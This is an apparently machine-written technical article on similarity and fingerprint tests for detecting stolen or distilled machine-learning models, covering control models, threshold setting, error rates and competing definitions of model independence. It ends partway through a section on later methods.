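# Independently trained control models in similarity tests for model theft, and the effect of training-data overlap

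## What a similarity test for model theft measures and why it needs controls

A similarity test for model theft is a way to judge whether one machine-learning model derives from another. The owner of a *victim model* suspects that a competitor's product, the *suspect model*, is a *pirated model*, meaning either a modified copy of the victim or a model trained on the victim's answers. A tester gives the suspect a set of inputs, measures how closely its behaviour resembles the victim's, and treats a close resemblance as evidence of copying.

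Two companies that train similar networks on similar data for the same task will end up with similar models, even if neither has taken anything from the other. The tester therefore also needs *control models*, which are known to have been trained independently, to measure how much similarity arises without theft.

### How models get stolen, and what a tester can see

The first way to steal a model is to take its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), whose *IPGuard* is an early test for image classifiers, mention an insider who sells the weights to a competitor and an attacker who takes them with malware. A thief will usually alter the copy before putting it on the market, for example by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data) or pruning it (removing weights that contribute little). Sun, Zhang and Li (2024), in *DeepCore*,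 add adversarial training, in which the thief trains the copy on inputs altered to mislead it. This shifts the boundaries between the model's categories, and many tests rely on those boundaries.

The second route is extraction, in which the thief never sees the weights. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The thief collects unlabelled inputs, adds some synthetic ones, sends both to the victim's public interface and trains a new model on the answers, repeating the cycle until the new model performs well enough. This *extracted model* has its own weights and may have a different architecture.

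With language models the same technique is called distillation, and most of it is lawful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, which AI laboratories routinely do with their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls the objectionable kind adversarial distillation, and defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI later made similar accusations against those three companies and against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory of September 2026 on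 distillation by Chinese developers. An owner's query logs can show that somebody collected answers on this scale. A similarity test is meant to determine whether a particular released model learned from them.

The methods available to a tester depend on access to the suspect model. A tester with white-box access has the suspect's weights and can compare them, or the model's internal activity, with the victim's. A tester with black-box access can only send queries and read outputs. Disputes will often start with black-box access, since a company that sells access to a model through an interface has no reason to publish its weights. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) judged output-only tests less reliable because outputs vary between runs while weights stay fixed.

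That gap has narrowed. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested an output-only method on six victim language models. It classified between 82 and 96 per cent of suspects correctly and beat three weight-access methods on five of the six victims, while four other output-only methods scored from 29 to 85 per cent. But all the pirated models in this experiment used the victim's own weights, sometimes altered by fine-tuning or by merging with another model, and sometimes only given new instructions. None was made by extraction, so the percentages do not apply to the distillation disputes. Full access to the suspect's weights would not settle those disputes by itself either, since an extracted model need not share any weights with its victim.

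### A fingerprint test in four steps

A *fingerprint* is a set of inputs, or the responses to them, chosen to distinguish the victim and its derivatives from other models. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" more broadly, for any method of verifying a model's identity or provenance. IPGuard is old for this field but simple, and later tests follow the same four steps.

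1. The tester uses the victim to choose the inputs. Cao and colleagues look for images close to the victim's classification boundary, where a small change to the image would change the label.
2. The tester sends these inputs to the suspect and records the answers.
3. The tester computes a *similarity score*. In IPGuard this is the share of fingerprint inputs on which the suspect gives the victim's label, so that 80 matches out of 100 make a score of 0.80.
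4. The tester compares the score with a *threshold* and calls the suspect pirated if the score is higher.

In the first step, IPGuard chooses inputs that lie near the classifier's decision boundary but not on it. If an input is exactly on the boundary, even slight fine-tuning can flip its label, so the thief's copy no longer matches. If an input is far from the boundary, any competent classifier will label it the same way, so a match isn't evidence of copying.

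Other tests compare the models differently. Sun and colleagues use artificial inputs that the victim places in each category with extreme confidence, and compare the strength of the two models' responses instead of their labels. Peng and colleagues compute a single pattern of noise that changes the victim's answer on almost any image, add it to a selection of images, and record how the suspect's outputs shift. Yang and colleagues have the suspect answer ordinary prompts, then calculate the probability the victim assigns to each successive word or word fragment in those answers.

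These scores have no common unit, so a 0.80 from one method cannot be compared with a 0.80 from another. Some methods report a distance, where a lower number means a closer match. Each score therefore needs to be compared with a reference value from the same test.

In watermarking, the main alternative, the owner alters training so that the model gives prearranged, abnormal answers to certain inputs, and can later check whether a suspect model gives the same answers. A fingerprint test uses traits that the finished model already has, so it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy and works on models that were never watermarked.

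### Why resemblance alone proves nothing

Nobody planted the traits in a fingerprint, so an honest competitor's model may have them too. For example, suppose two image classifiers each label 95 per cent of a set of ordinary images correctly. Even if they never get the same image wrong, their mistakes cover only 10 per cent of the images, and both give the correct label on the other 90 per cent. They therefore agree on at least 90 per cent of the images, even if they were built independently. Only the last ten percentage points of agreement can help distinguish a stolen copy from an independent model.

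One response is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, do this for a slightly different quantity, the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors fall independently, the expected share is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For two classifiers at 95 per cent this comes to 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. With c_obs for the share actually observed, the corrected measure is

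κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

which is 0 when the overlap is no greater than chance and 1 when it is complete. An observed share of 0.95, which sounds damning, gives a κ of only about 0.47. For two perfect classifiers κ has no value at all, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out, because there are no errors to compare.

But a κ well above zero is not a sign of theft either. κ corrects for accuracy by assuming that the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, which leaves other innocent causes of resemblance, such as independently trained models finding the same images hard. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image-recognition networks trained on the public image collection ImageNet and found that their errors were remarkably consistent whatever the architecture. In all three experiments that made this comparison, the networks resembled each other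 more than human observers did.

Language models show the same tendency. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies and architectures, which suggests that the problem will grow as models improve. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two, and we can't tell from the agreement rate why they match.

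Two papers from 2026 also found that language models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

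None of these studies was designed to detect theft. They are good evidence that strong resemblance is common among models on the market. But because none established that its models were strictly independent of one another, a tester cannot use them to determine how much of that resemblance would remain if every developer had worked alone.

### What control models estimate

The tester needs to know that last quantity for the suspect, which means knowing how similar the model would be to the victim if its maker had worked independently. Nobody can observe this directly, because the suspect has only one training history. But the tester can take models whose makers used neither the victim's weights nor its outputs, test them with the same fingerprint and compute the same score. Their scores estimate the range that independent training produces.

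The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the controls match the suspect. A chess program would be a poor control in a dispute over image classifiers, since it would score low simply because it does a different task. The informative controls are *homologous models*, which are independent models for the same task with a similar architecture or similar training data. Papers define "independent" differently. Peng and colleagues describe homologous models as "highly similar but considered independent", and that similarity makes them a demanding comparison.

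Some tests build a comparison with other models into the score itself. Yang and colleagues measure how close the suspect is to the victim and to three public reference models, and the score is high only if the suspect is close to the victim and clearly closer to it than to the others. This accounts for the resemblance that all language models share. It probably works less well when the suspect was trained independently on much the same data as the victim, because such a model could be closer to the victim than to any of the three reference models without having taken anything from it.

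### The two errors and who pays for them

A *false positive* is an independent model that the test flags as pirated, and a *false negative* is a pirated model that it misses. Sun and colleagues measure false positives by the share of homologous models that their method flags, and false negatives by the share of pirated models that it misses. Testers use control models to measure the false positive rate. To measure the false negative rate, they have to make some pirated models on purpose and count how many the test misses. Catching every copy is little evidence that a test works until its false positive rate is known, because a test that flagged every model would also catch every copy.

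*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a high threshold makes false accusations difficult but lets a stolen model evade detection more easily, while a low threshold does the reverse. There are several rules for setting the threshold, and all of them require weighing the harm of a false accusation against the quite different harm of a missed theft.

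A false positive harms a developer who did nothing wrong. Cao and colleagues expect an owner with a positive result to collect further evidence and perhaps file a lawsuit. The accused developer then has to pay for a defence, may have to open its training records to a competitor, and may lose customers long before a court rules. The accuser may also be dishonest. Liu and colleagues argue that a scheme cannot settle legal ownership if a dishonest accuser can use it to win against independent models. Yang and colleagues, whose method is among the most accurate so far, still want its results used as supporting evidence and not as definitive proof.

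A false negative leaves the developer of a stolen model without a remedy. The developer has paid for the data, the computing and the failed attempts, and now competes with a rival that avoided much of that expense. Sun and colleagues put the cost of training a model like GPT-3, which dates from 2020, above 12 million dollars. Anthropic says that distillation can deliver powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. The copier can also cite the negative result as a defence.

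### An invented case

Suppose the owner of an image classifier builds a fingerprint of 100 inputs, and a competitor's model gives the same label as the owner's model on 80 of them, for a score of 0.80. The tester runs the same inputs through ten independently trained control models, which score between 0.20 and 0.35. The competitor's model scores far above every control, so the owner has a serious case that it was stolen.

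The competitor then objects that all ten controls were trained on other image collections, whereas its own model was trained on the same public collection as the victim and has the same architecture. The tester confirms this and trains ten new controls on that collection with that architecture, using nothing from the victim. The new controls score between 0.70 and 0.85. The suspect's 0.80 is therefore ordinary for a model with its background, and the test gives no grounds for an accusation. It does not clear the competitor either, because a pirated model might also score 0.80 on this fingerprint.

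## Deciding what counts as an independent model

In the invented case, the second set of controls was fair only if training on the same public collection as the victim is not theft. A tester has to settle questions like this before training any controls, and researchers have settled them differently. In *Copy, Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained networks from scratch on the victim's training data, with new random starting weights, and counted them as innocent. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) also trained networks from scratch on the victim's training data, but counted them as stolen.

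If such a network scores 0.80 on a similarity test, a tester who considers it stolen needs a threshold below 0.80, and one who doesn't needs a threshold above it. They cannot settle this disagreement by taking more measurements.

### Four definitions

Peng and colleagues judge whether a model is independent by where its training labels come from. An honest owner trains on inputs x paired with their true labels l(x), while a thief pairs the inputs with the victim's answers f(x). Two owners who train on true labels therefore have independent models, even if their data, architectures and training methods are similar and the resulting models are alike. Accordingly, Peng and colleagues drew the training sets of their control models, called homologous models, from the same collection as the victim's, so that they overlapped with the victim's training set. Their formal definition of piracy covers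 only extraction, not theft of the weights.

Sun and colleagues define homologous models as models "legally trained by others", with any architecture and any rate of training-data overlap, and their controls range from no overlap to complete overlap. They count extracted models and modified copies of the victim as pirated. Neither category covers a model trained on leaked private records. It isn't homologous, because it wasn't legally trained, and it isn't pirated, because its maker used neither the victim's weights nor its outputs.

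Maini and colleagues consider a model stolen if its training drew on the victim's private records, whether directly or through the victim's model. Their method, dataset inference, checks whether the suspect treats those records differently from records it has not seen. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, a model with a different architecture trained from scratch on the victim's data produced an effect of 1.40. A model extracted by training on the victim's labels produced 1.01, and the control, trained on its own data, produced −0.40. The model trained from scratch, which Chen and colleagues would have used as a control, looked more clearly stolen than the extracted model.

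*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Zhu and colleagues test the hypothesis that the finished weights are statistically independent. They treat everything except the starting weights as a fixed part of the training procedure, so the victim's answers count as training data like any other. As a demanding control, they trained two language models with the same architecture on the same text, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and they report no false positives on the pair.

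### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the four definitions to five ways of building a suspect model. "Stolen" means that the model counts as pirated under that definition. Zhu and colleagues make no claim about theft, so their column shows only whether each model counts as independent.

| How the suspect's maker built it | Peng and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Maini and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
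|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on the same public data as the victim | independent | independent | independent | independent |
| From scratch, on the victim's leaked private data | independent | neither | stolen | independent |
| By fine-tuning the public base model that the victim also started from, on separate data | independent | independent | independent | not independent |
| From scratch, on the victim's outputs | stolen | stolen | stolen | independent |
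| By fine-tuning a copy of the victim | not covered | stolen | stolen | not independent |

Training on the same public data is the only case with the same answer in every column. Even in that case, Maini and colleagues' approach is limited in practice, because an owner who trained entirely on public data has no private records to test with.

The row on the victim's outputs matters most for current disputes over distillation. A developer accused of distilling a competitor's model could pass Zhu and colleagues' test even if the accusation is true. Recent work on language models also differs on this. *Stemma* (2026) counts distilled models as derivatives that a test should find. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by post-processing the original, for example by further training or by storing its weights at lower precision, and contrasts this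 with independent training from scratch. A model trained from scratch on the victim's answers doesn't clearly fit either category. Detection rates from the two papers therefore measure partly different things.

Two models can be dependent because they share a public base model, even if neither took anything from the other. Zhu and colleagues count Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 as dependent, for example, because both derive from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The dependence comes from shared ancestry. Whether anyone did wrong is a question of licensing. If the victim and the suspect share a public base, the useful controls are other models that start from that base. Any two descendants of the base would look suspiciously close when compared with models trained from scratch.

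A test's results can differ from what its definition implies in the table. *Holmes* (2025) applied dataset inference to image models fine-tuned on different datasets, and the test flagged them as stolen, although by Maini and colleagues' definition they should not count as stolen from one another.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also define a suspect as independent if it is statistically unrelated to the victim's randomised training run, including the order in which the victim saw its data. A model trained on the same records in a different random order therefore counts as independent. A model trained on the victim's answers should not, because those answers depend on the victim's training run, but the experiments covered fine-tuned and merged models, not distilled ones. This definition is closer than Zhu and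 colleagues' to what owners complain about, but the owner needs a record of the training order to apply it.

A good definition also helps little if the controls don't cover the cases it allows. *VeriDIP* (2023) defines an independent model as one trained separately and not derived from the victim, which allows any amount of shared data. But its 50 independent models for each dataset were all trained on separate records or different datasets. Their low scores don't show how a model would score if an honest developer had trained it on the victim's public training set.

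### Indifference

Once the tester has decided which choices are lawful, the test should not penalise a developer for making them. This property is *indifference*, and we can state it exactly. Let V be the victim, S(V, M) the similarity score of a model M, and t the threshold. Let c be any lawful combination of overlap rate, architecture and other training choices, and let M_c be an independent model trained under c. Its score varies from one training run to the next. The test is indifferent at level α if

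P(S(V, M_c) > t) ≤ α for every lawful c.

Here α is the highest false positive rate the tester will accept, such as 0.01. The chance of a false positive may vary between combinations, as long as it never exceeds α. For a test that reports a distance, the inequality inside the brackets is reversed.

The words "for every" make this requirement much more demanding than a low overall false positive rate. Suppose a tester scores 1,000 independent models, 100 of which share all their training data with the victim, and the test flags ten, all from that 100. The false positive rate is 1 per cent overall but 10 per cent for developers who used the victim's public dataset. Those developers are also much more likely than the others to end up in a dispute.

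Published error rates are usually overall rates. *Stemma* reports detection at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Its benchmark sensibly includes unrelated models with similar architectures and training recipes, but the rate is still specific to that mix of models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for having no provable control over errors, and proposes a way to hold false attributions to a chosen level with any similarity score. Such a guarantee amounts to indifference only if it holds separately for each lawful combination.

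A weaker requirement is that the average score of independent models should not change with overlap or architecture. This is easier to check, but it doesn't prevent false positives. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and independent models with no overlap all score close to 0.30, while at full overlap nine in ten score 0.25 and the tenth scores 0.75. The average is 0.30 in both groups, but the false positive rate rises from zero to 10 per cent.

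Averages can also move without doing any harm. In Peng and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the average similarity of homologous models ranged from 0.05 for one architecture to 0.30 for another, while pirated models averaged 0.99 or more. A threshold of, say, 0.90 would leave plenty of room above both averages. (This doesn't establish indifference at 1 per cent, since there were only about ten homologous models for each architecture.)

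Their own decision rule nevertheless compares averages. It classifies a suspect as pirated if its average similarity over a set of fingerprints is significantly higher than the average for homologous models. The rule worked in their experiments, where the gap between pirated and homologous models was enormous. But in general, many independent models will be slightly above the homologous average, and with enough fingerprints a significance test will detect even a tiny excess, so the rule would misclassify these models as pirated.

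Some similarity scores can't catch every derived model without also flagging independent ones. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2 and other models assign to the next word or word fragment. CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, was less similar to it than the original LLaMA and Amber, which were both trained independently. Any threshold that caught CodeLlama would therefore also flag the other two. Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

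A test for model theft should be indifferent to at least the following:

- **Overlap.** Many developers train on the same public collections, and complete overlap is lawful if the data are.
- **Architecture.** The best-known designs are public, so using the victim's design is not evidence of copying.
- **Optimiser**, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. For one architecture in Peng and colleagues' experiments on small clothing images, switching optimisers moved the average similarity of homologous models from almost zero to 0.09.
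- **Random seed**, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Two developers who run the same public training script with its default seed may even start from identical weights. They would not be independent by Zhu and colleagues' definition, though neither has stolen anything.
- **Accuracy.** A test that reacts to the agreement that accuracy alone produces punishes good engineering.

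The test must detect copied weights, even if the thief has altered them, and models trained on the victim model's outputs. A change of architecture should not prevent it from detecting an extracted model. Meeting these requirements is harder if the test must also ignore everything two honest developers' models might share, because the score may then have little information left to identify a stolen model.

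### Why data theft needs a separate claim

Leaked private data is the hardest case for any single definition of theft. Two developers could run the same script with the same seed on the same records, one with a licence for the records and the other with a leaked copy. Their models can have identical weights, in which case no similarity score can show which one is lawful, and an investigator has to look at contracts, access logs and emails instead.

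If a tester counts training on leaked data as model theft, the test has to flag the second developer's model. It will then flag the first developer's model too, so it is no longer indifferent to overlap in training data. It is better to separate two claims. The first is model theft, meaning that the suspect model derives from the victim model's weights or outputs. The second is data theft, meaning that the suspect model's maker trained on particular records without permission. The second developer's model then counts as independent of the victim model, though its maker still has to answer for the data.

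Claims of model theft and data theft need different controls. For model theft, the tester compares the suspect model with other models. For data theft, the usual method compares one model's behaviour on the disputed records with its behaviour on a held-out set it has never seen. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) requires both sets to come from the same distribution, meaning that they must be alike in everything except possible use in training. It also requires the claimant to keep the held-out set private.

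A matching held-out set is difficult to obtain in practice. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences in topic between blog posts led to false accusations, and pointed out that a dishonest author could deliberately choose a mismatched set. It proposes generating the held-out text artificially. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that, on sets the size of a typical benchmark, this approach mostly detected the difference between real and synthetic text.

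Even a sound data test might not identify a wrongdoer. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) imagine two companies that buy from a vendor of synthetic financial data. The vendor generates a separate dataset for each client from the same distribution, so the companies' datasets can be private and still look alike. They also showed that dataset inference can flag a model trained on such data even though its training set shares no records with the victim's.

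For model theft, the most workable definition of an independent model is the one already used for control models, which is that the maker used neither the victim's weights nor its outputs. Under this definition, a model can share public training data with the victim and still be independent, but a model distilled from the victim is not. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) uses a stricter wording, "without any access" to the victim. Read literally, that would exclude a developer who had only tried a competitor's public chatbot.

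Even the narrower wording is hard to apply to language models. The public web now includes many chatbot answers, so a developer can train on some of the victim's outputs without ever querying it. None of the four definitions sets a limit on how many of these outputs an independent model can train on. A control trained on recent web text may also have learned from the victim, and its score would then overstate how closely a model would resemble the victim without any exposure to its outputs.

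## Building a set of control models

If the controls are less similar to the victim than an honest competitor's model would be, their scores are too low and the test flags honest developers' models as stolen. Controls that are too similar to the victim score too high, which lets stolen models pass. Most mistakes in building a control set lead to one of these two errors.

### Architecture, data and training settings

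A competitor may lawfully use the victim's architecture, so some controls should have it. Others should have different architectures, because a tester with black-box access usually doesn't know which one the suspect has. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) describes a fingerprint made of altered images that extracted models tend to misclassify in the same way as the victim, while independent models tend not to. In an experiment with 100 categories of small images, the victim was a ResNet20, a common image-recognition network. Independent ResNet20 models gave the victim's answer on 47 per cent of the fingerprint, compared with 34 per cent for independent VGG19 models and 61 per cent for independent MobileNetV2 models. A tester with only VGG19 controls would have found an independent MobileNetV2 very suspicious, and adding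 ResNet20 controls would have reduced that suspicion but not removed it.

The controls' training data should match what the suspect model's maker could lawfully have used. Lukas and colleagues also trained independent models on CINIC, which extends CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. These models matched the fingerprint significantly less often than independent models trained on CIFAR-10, the victim's training set. Controls trained only on CINIC would therefore make an honest model trained on CIFAR-10 look stolen. If the controls instead share all the victim's data, they may score higher than a stolen copy that the thief has altered, and the test would miss the theft. The tester should also check that nobody used the victim model to label the images, since a model trained on those labels would be extracted from the victim rather than independent.

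Every control needs its own random seed. Cao and colleagues explain that a new seed is enough to produce a different model, even with the same data and architecture, because training can settle on many different solutions and the starting weights influence which one it reaches. If the tester accidentally repeats the victim's seed and settings, the control may be almost identical to the victim, and a threshold set above its score would miss nearly every stolen model. If all the controls share a seed and settings, ten of them may be no more informative than one. The tester should also vary the optimiser and other settings within the range that competent developers use.

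Accuracy matters because a weak control is easy to tell from a good victim. For CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard on 80 independent models. Fifty had the victim's architecture and its accuracy of about 91 per cent, and ten VGG16 networks were slightly more accurate. The other 20 were ten small LeNet-5 networks, with accuracies of 64 to 67 per cent, and ten random forests (collections of decision trees), with accuracies of 40 or 41 per cent. They included the forests to show that the method can tell them from neural networks. But a classifier with 40 per cent accuracy could not compete commercially with one at 91 per cent, and such controls lower the overall false positive rate without showing how the test treats realistic competitors.

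A tester can also mistake an effect of accuracy for an effect of architecture. In the 100-category experiment, the VGG19 networks were the least accurate of the five architectures and matched the victim least, while the MobileNetV2 networks were the most accurate and matched it most. With only one average per architecture, we can't tell whether accuracy or architecture explains the difference. A tester can avoid this by training all the controls to about the suspect's accuracy.

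### Separate groups for separate jobs

Control models can help build the test by showing which inputs independent models answer differently from the victim. They can also help set the threshold, or measure how often the finished test flags an independent model. No control should be used for more than one of these three purposes. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides fingerprint tests into the choice of inputs, the representation of the answers and the final decision, and allows for an extra set of "calibration fingerprints" in the last step. Chen and colleagues, for example, derive their thresholds from independent models' scores.

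Suppose a tester has 10,000 candidate inputs, and every independent model has an even chance of giving the victim's answer on each. The tester keeps only the inputs on which none of ten controls gives the victim's answer. About ten inputs survive by chance, since 10,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 9.8. The ten controls all score exactly 0 on this fingerprint because the tester used them to select the inputs, but an eleventh independent model would score about 0.5. The false positive rate measured on the original ten is therefore zero at any threshold above 0, and it can't be used to estimate how often the test would flag a new independent model.

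Lukas and colleagues met a milder version of this problem. They trained 18 extracted and 18 independent models on CIFAR-10, all with the victim's architecture, and used them to search for images with a high value of

Confer(x) = Transfer(S, x) · (1 − Transfer(R, x)).

Here Transfer(S, x) is the share of extracted models that give the victim's wrong label for image x, and Transfer(R, x) is the share of independent models that do. An image scores 1 if every extracted model gives the victim's wrong label and no independent model does. They kept only images that scored at least 0.95. Scores were nearly perfect on the 36 models used in the search. On five new extracted and five new independent models, the average score fell to 0.49 with the smallest alterations to the images, and lower with larger ones. The new extracted models gave the victim's label on 85 per cent of the fingerprint images,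 and the new independent models did so on 42 per cent.

This was still a good fingerprint. Lukas and colleagues tested it on another ten unseen models and reported an AUC of 1.0. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pirated model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. But a tester who set the threshold from the 18 independent models used in the search would have set it far too low, because new independent models matched the fingerprint much more often than those 18 did.

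The same reasoning applies to the threshold. If the tester sets it just above the highest-scoring control, none of the controls used to set it can be a false positive. To measure how often the test wrongly flags independent models, the tester needs controls that were not used to build the test or set the threshold.

The number of these held-out controls determines how low an error rate the tester can claim. If the test flags none of n controls, each drawn independently from the kind of model in question, the true false positive rate could still be as high as

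1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95 per cent confidence. That is 26 per cent for ten controls and 4.9 per cent for 60. Bringing it down to 1 per cent takes 299.

### A worked case: universal perturbations and a trained encoder

Peng and colleagues published one of the more complete recipes for pirated and independent models together. Their fingerprint starts from a *universal adversarial perturbation*, a single pattern of noise v that changes the victim's answer on most images. If f(x) is the victim's list of confidence values for image x, and the category with the highest value is its answer, then v has to satisfy

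P(answer of f on x + v ≠ answer of f on x) ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

The number δ is the share of images on which the noise may fail, and ξ limits its strength. In the experiments, the noise patterns succeeded on more than 80 per cent of images. Peng and colleagues expect an extracted model to inherit the victim's weakness to such noise, because it learned its category boundaries from the victim's answers. An independent model's boundaries come from a separate training run. In a preliminary check on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images, Peng and colleagues computed many patterns for each model and compared their directions. By their measure, the mismatch with the victim was a third as large for pirated models as for independent ones.

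A tester with black-box access can't compute these patterns for the suspect, only observe how it responds to the victim's. To choose the images for this, Peng and colleagues use K-means, a standard procedure that sorts items into a fixed number of clusters of similar items. They cluster the victim's training images by the values that each image produces in the victim's last layer, then take one image from each of 100 clusters. This spreads the images across the categories, so that the noise pushes them over many different boundaries. The tester sends each image to the suspect with and without the noise, and the resulting fingerprint is the list

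[f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(x₁₀₀), f(x₁₀₀ + v)],

where f is now the suspect.

An *encoder*, a small neural network, turns each such list into a vector. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the suspect's vector and the victim's, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Peng and colleagues train the encoder by contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of the victim and its pirated models closer together and those of independent models further away. To get more training examples from a few models, they produce 200 versions of each fingerprint by replacing the images with close neighbours. Controls used to train the encoder therefore shape the score and can't be used to test it fairly.

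The models came from three image collections, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For each collection the recipe was as follows.

1. Train the victim on half of the training set.
2. Train each independent model on a sample of the same size from the full training set, which overlaps with the victim's half.
3. Make pirated models by extraction.
4. Train ten pirated and ten independent models for each of four architectures other than the victim's.
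5. Use five pirated and five independent models to train the encoder, and test it on the rest.

For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, this makes 4 × 20 = 80 models each, or 81 with the victim. For FashionMNIST, Peng and colleagues also used three optimisers, which makes 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 models, or 241 with the victim. After they trained the encoder, they had 35 independent models left for testing on each of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and 115 on FashionMNIST.

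The method reached an AUC of 1.0 on FashionMNIST, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard. Differences in accuracy can't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the victim, the independent models and the extracted models were all about 89 to 92 per cent accurate. IPGuard was at a disadvantage, though, because Cao and colleagues had tested it on modified copies of the victim's weights, not on models trained from the victim's answers. Lukas and colleagues found that IPGuard's inputs produced the victim's label in about 18 per cent of cases on extracted models and 16 per cent on independent ones. Its low AUC therefore comes mainly from missing extracted models, and is weak evidence of how well either method avoids accusing honest competitors.

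An AUC of 1.0 also doesn't measure the size of the gap between pirated and independent models, as Cao and colleagues point out. Here the gaps between the average scores were large. The smallest for any architecture was 0.77 on FashionMNIST, 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on TinyImageNet. But individual scores varied a good deal. For one architecture on FashionMNIST, the independent models trained with a standard optimiser averaged 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, these figures are possible only if nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, with roughly one in ten close to 1. These were probably scores for single fingerprints, which the method averages before classifying a model, so a tester who relied on one fingerprint could easily have accused an honest developer.

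Peng and colleagues also tried reusing an encoder to save on training. They took an encoder trained for one victim and applied it to a second, independent victim, along with ten pirated and ten independent models. The pirated models scored 0.85 on average and the independent ones 0.33. An owner with several products could therefore reuse an encoder, but would still need new controls to set the threshold, because independent models score much lower than 0.33 under an encoder trained for the victim being tested.

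### The missing controls and a two-by-two design

In all three experiments, no other model shared the victim's architecture, which was ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. The pirated and independent models used the same set of other architectures so that the encoder couldn't use architecture to tell them apart. But the hardest case may be an honest competitor who trains a ResNet18 on the same public images, and no such model was used to train or test the encoder.

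The closest substitutes were the independent ResNet34 networks, which use a deeper version of the victim's design. Their scores on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.05, the lowest of the four architectures. However, Peng and colleagues report that they trained that encoder on ResNet34 networks and that it worked best on that architecture. The low scores may show only that the encoder had learned to separate ResNet34 networks from the victim.

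A better control set would cross architecture with training data.

| | Victim's training data | Other data for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's architecture | Retrain the victim's design with new seeds | Train the victim's design on other records |
| Other architectures | Train other designs on the victim's data | Train other designs on other records |

Comparing the two columns shows how shared data affects the score, and comparing the two rows shows how a shared architecture affects it. The tester needs all four cells because the two effects may not be additive. Suppose independent models with different architectures and different data average 0.10, and sharing either the architecture or the data raises this to 0.20. Adding the two increases predicts an average of 0.30 for models that share both. The real average might be 0.60, because two networks of the same design may learn the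 same quirks from the same images. A tester who had measured only the other three cells might then consider a threshold of 0.50 safe, but it would wrongly flag most independent models that share both architecture and data.

The controls in Peng and colleagues' recipe belong somewhere between the two columns of the bottom row, because a uniformly random half of the training set would share about half of its records with the victim's half. Peng and colleagues varied the overlap in a separate experiment. The CIFAR-10 controls in Cao and colleagues' test cover every cell in the left column, with 50 in the top cell, but none in the right column.

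"Other data" can mean new records from the same source or records from a different source, and the tester should say which. Even control models in the bottom right cell can produce false matches. In *Holmes*, for example, dataset inference misjudged a VGG16 and a ResNet18 that were fine-tuned on separate halves of one training set.

### How later methods use independent models

Two 2026 methods by the same four researchers include independent models with the victim's architecture in their tests. Both use very few controls to build the fingerprint and many more to check it.

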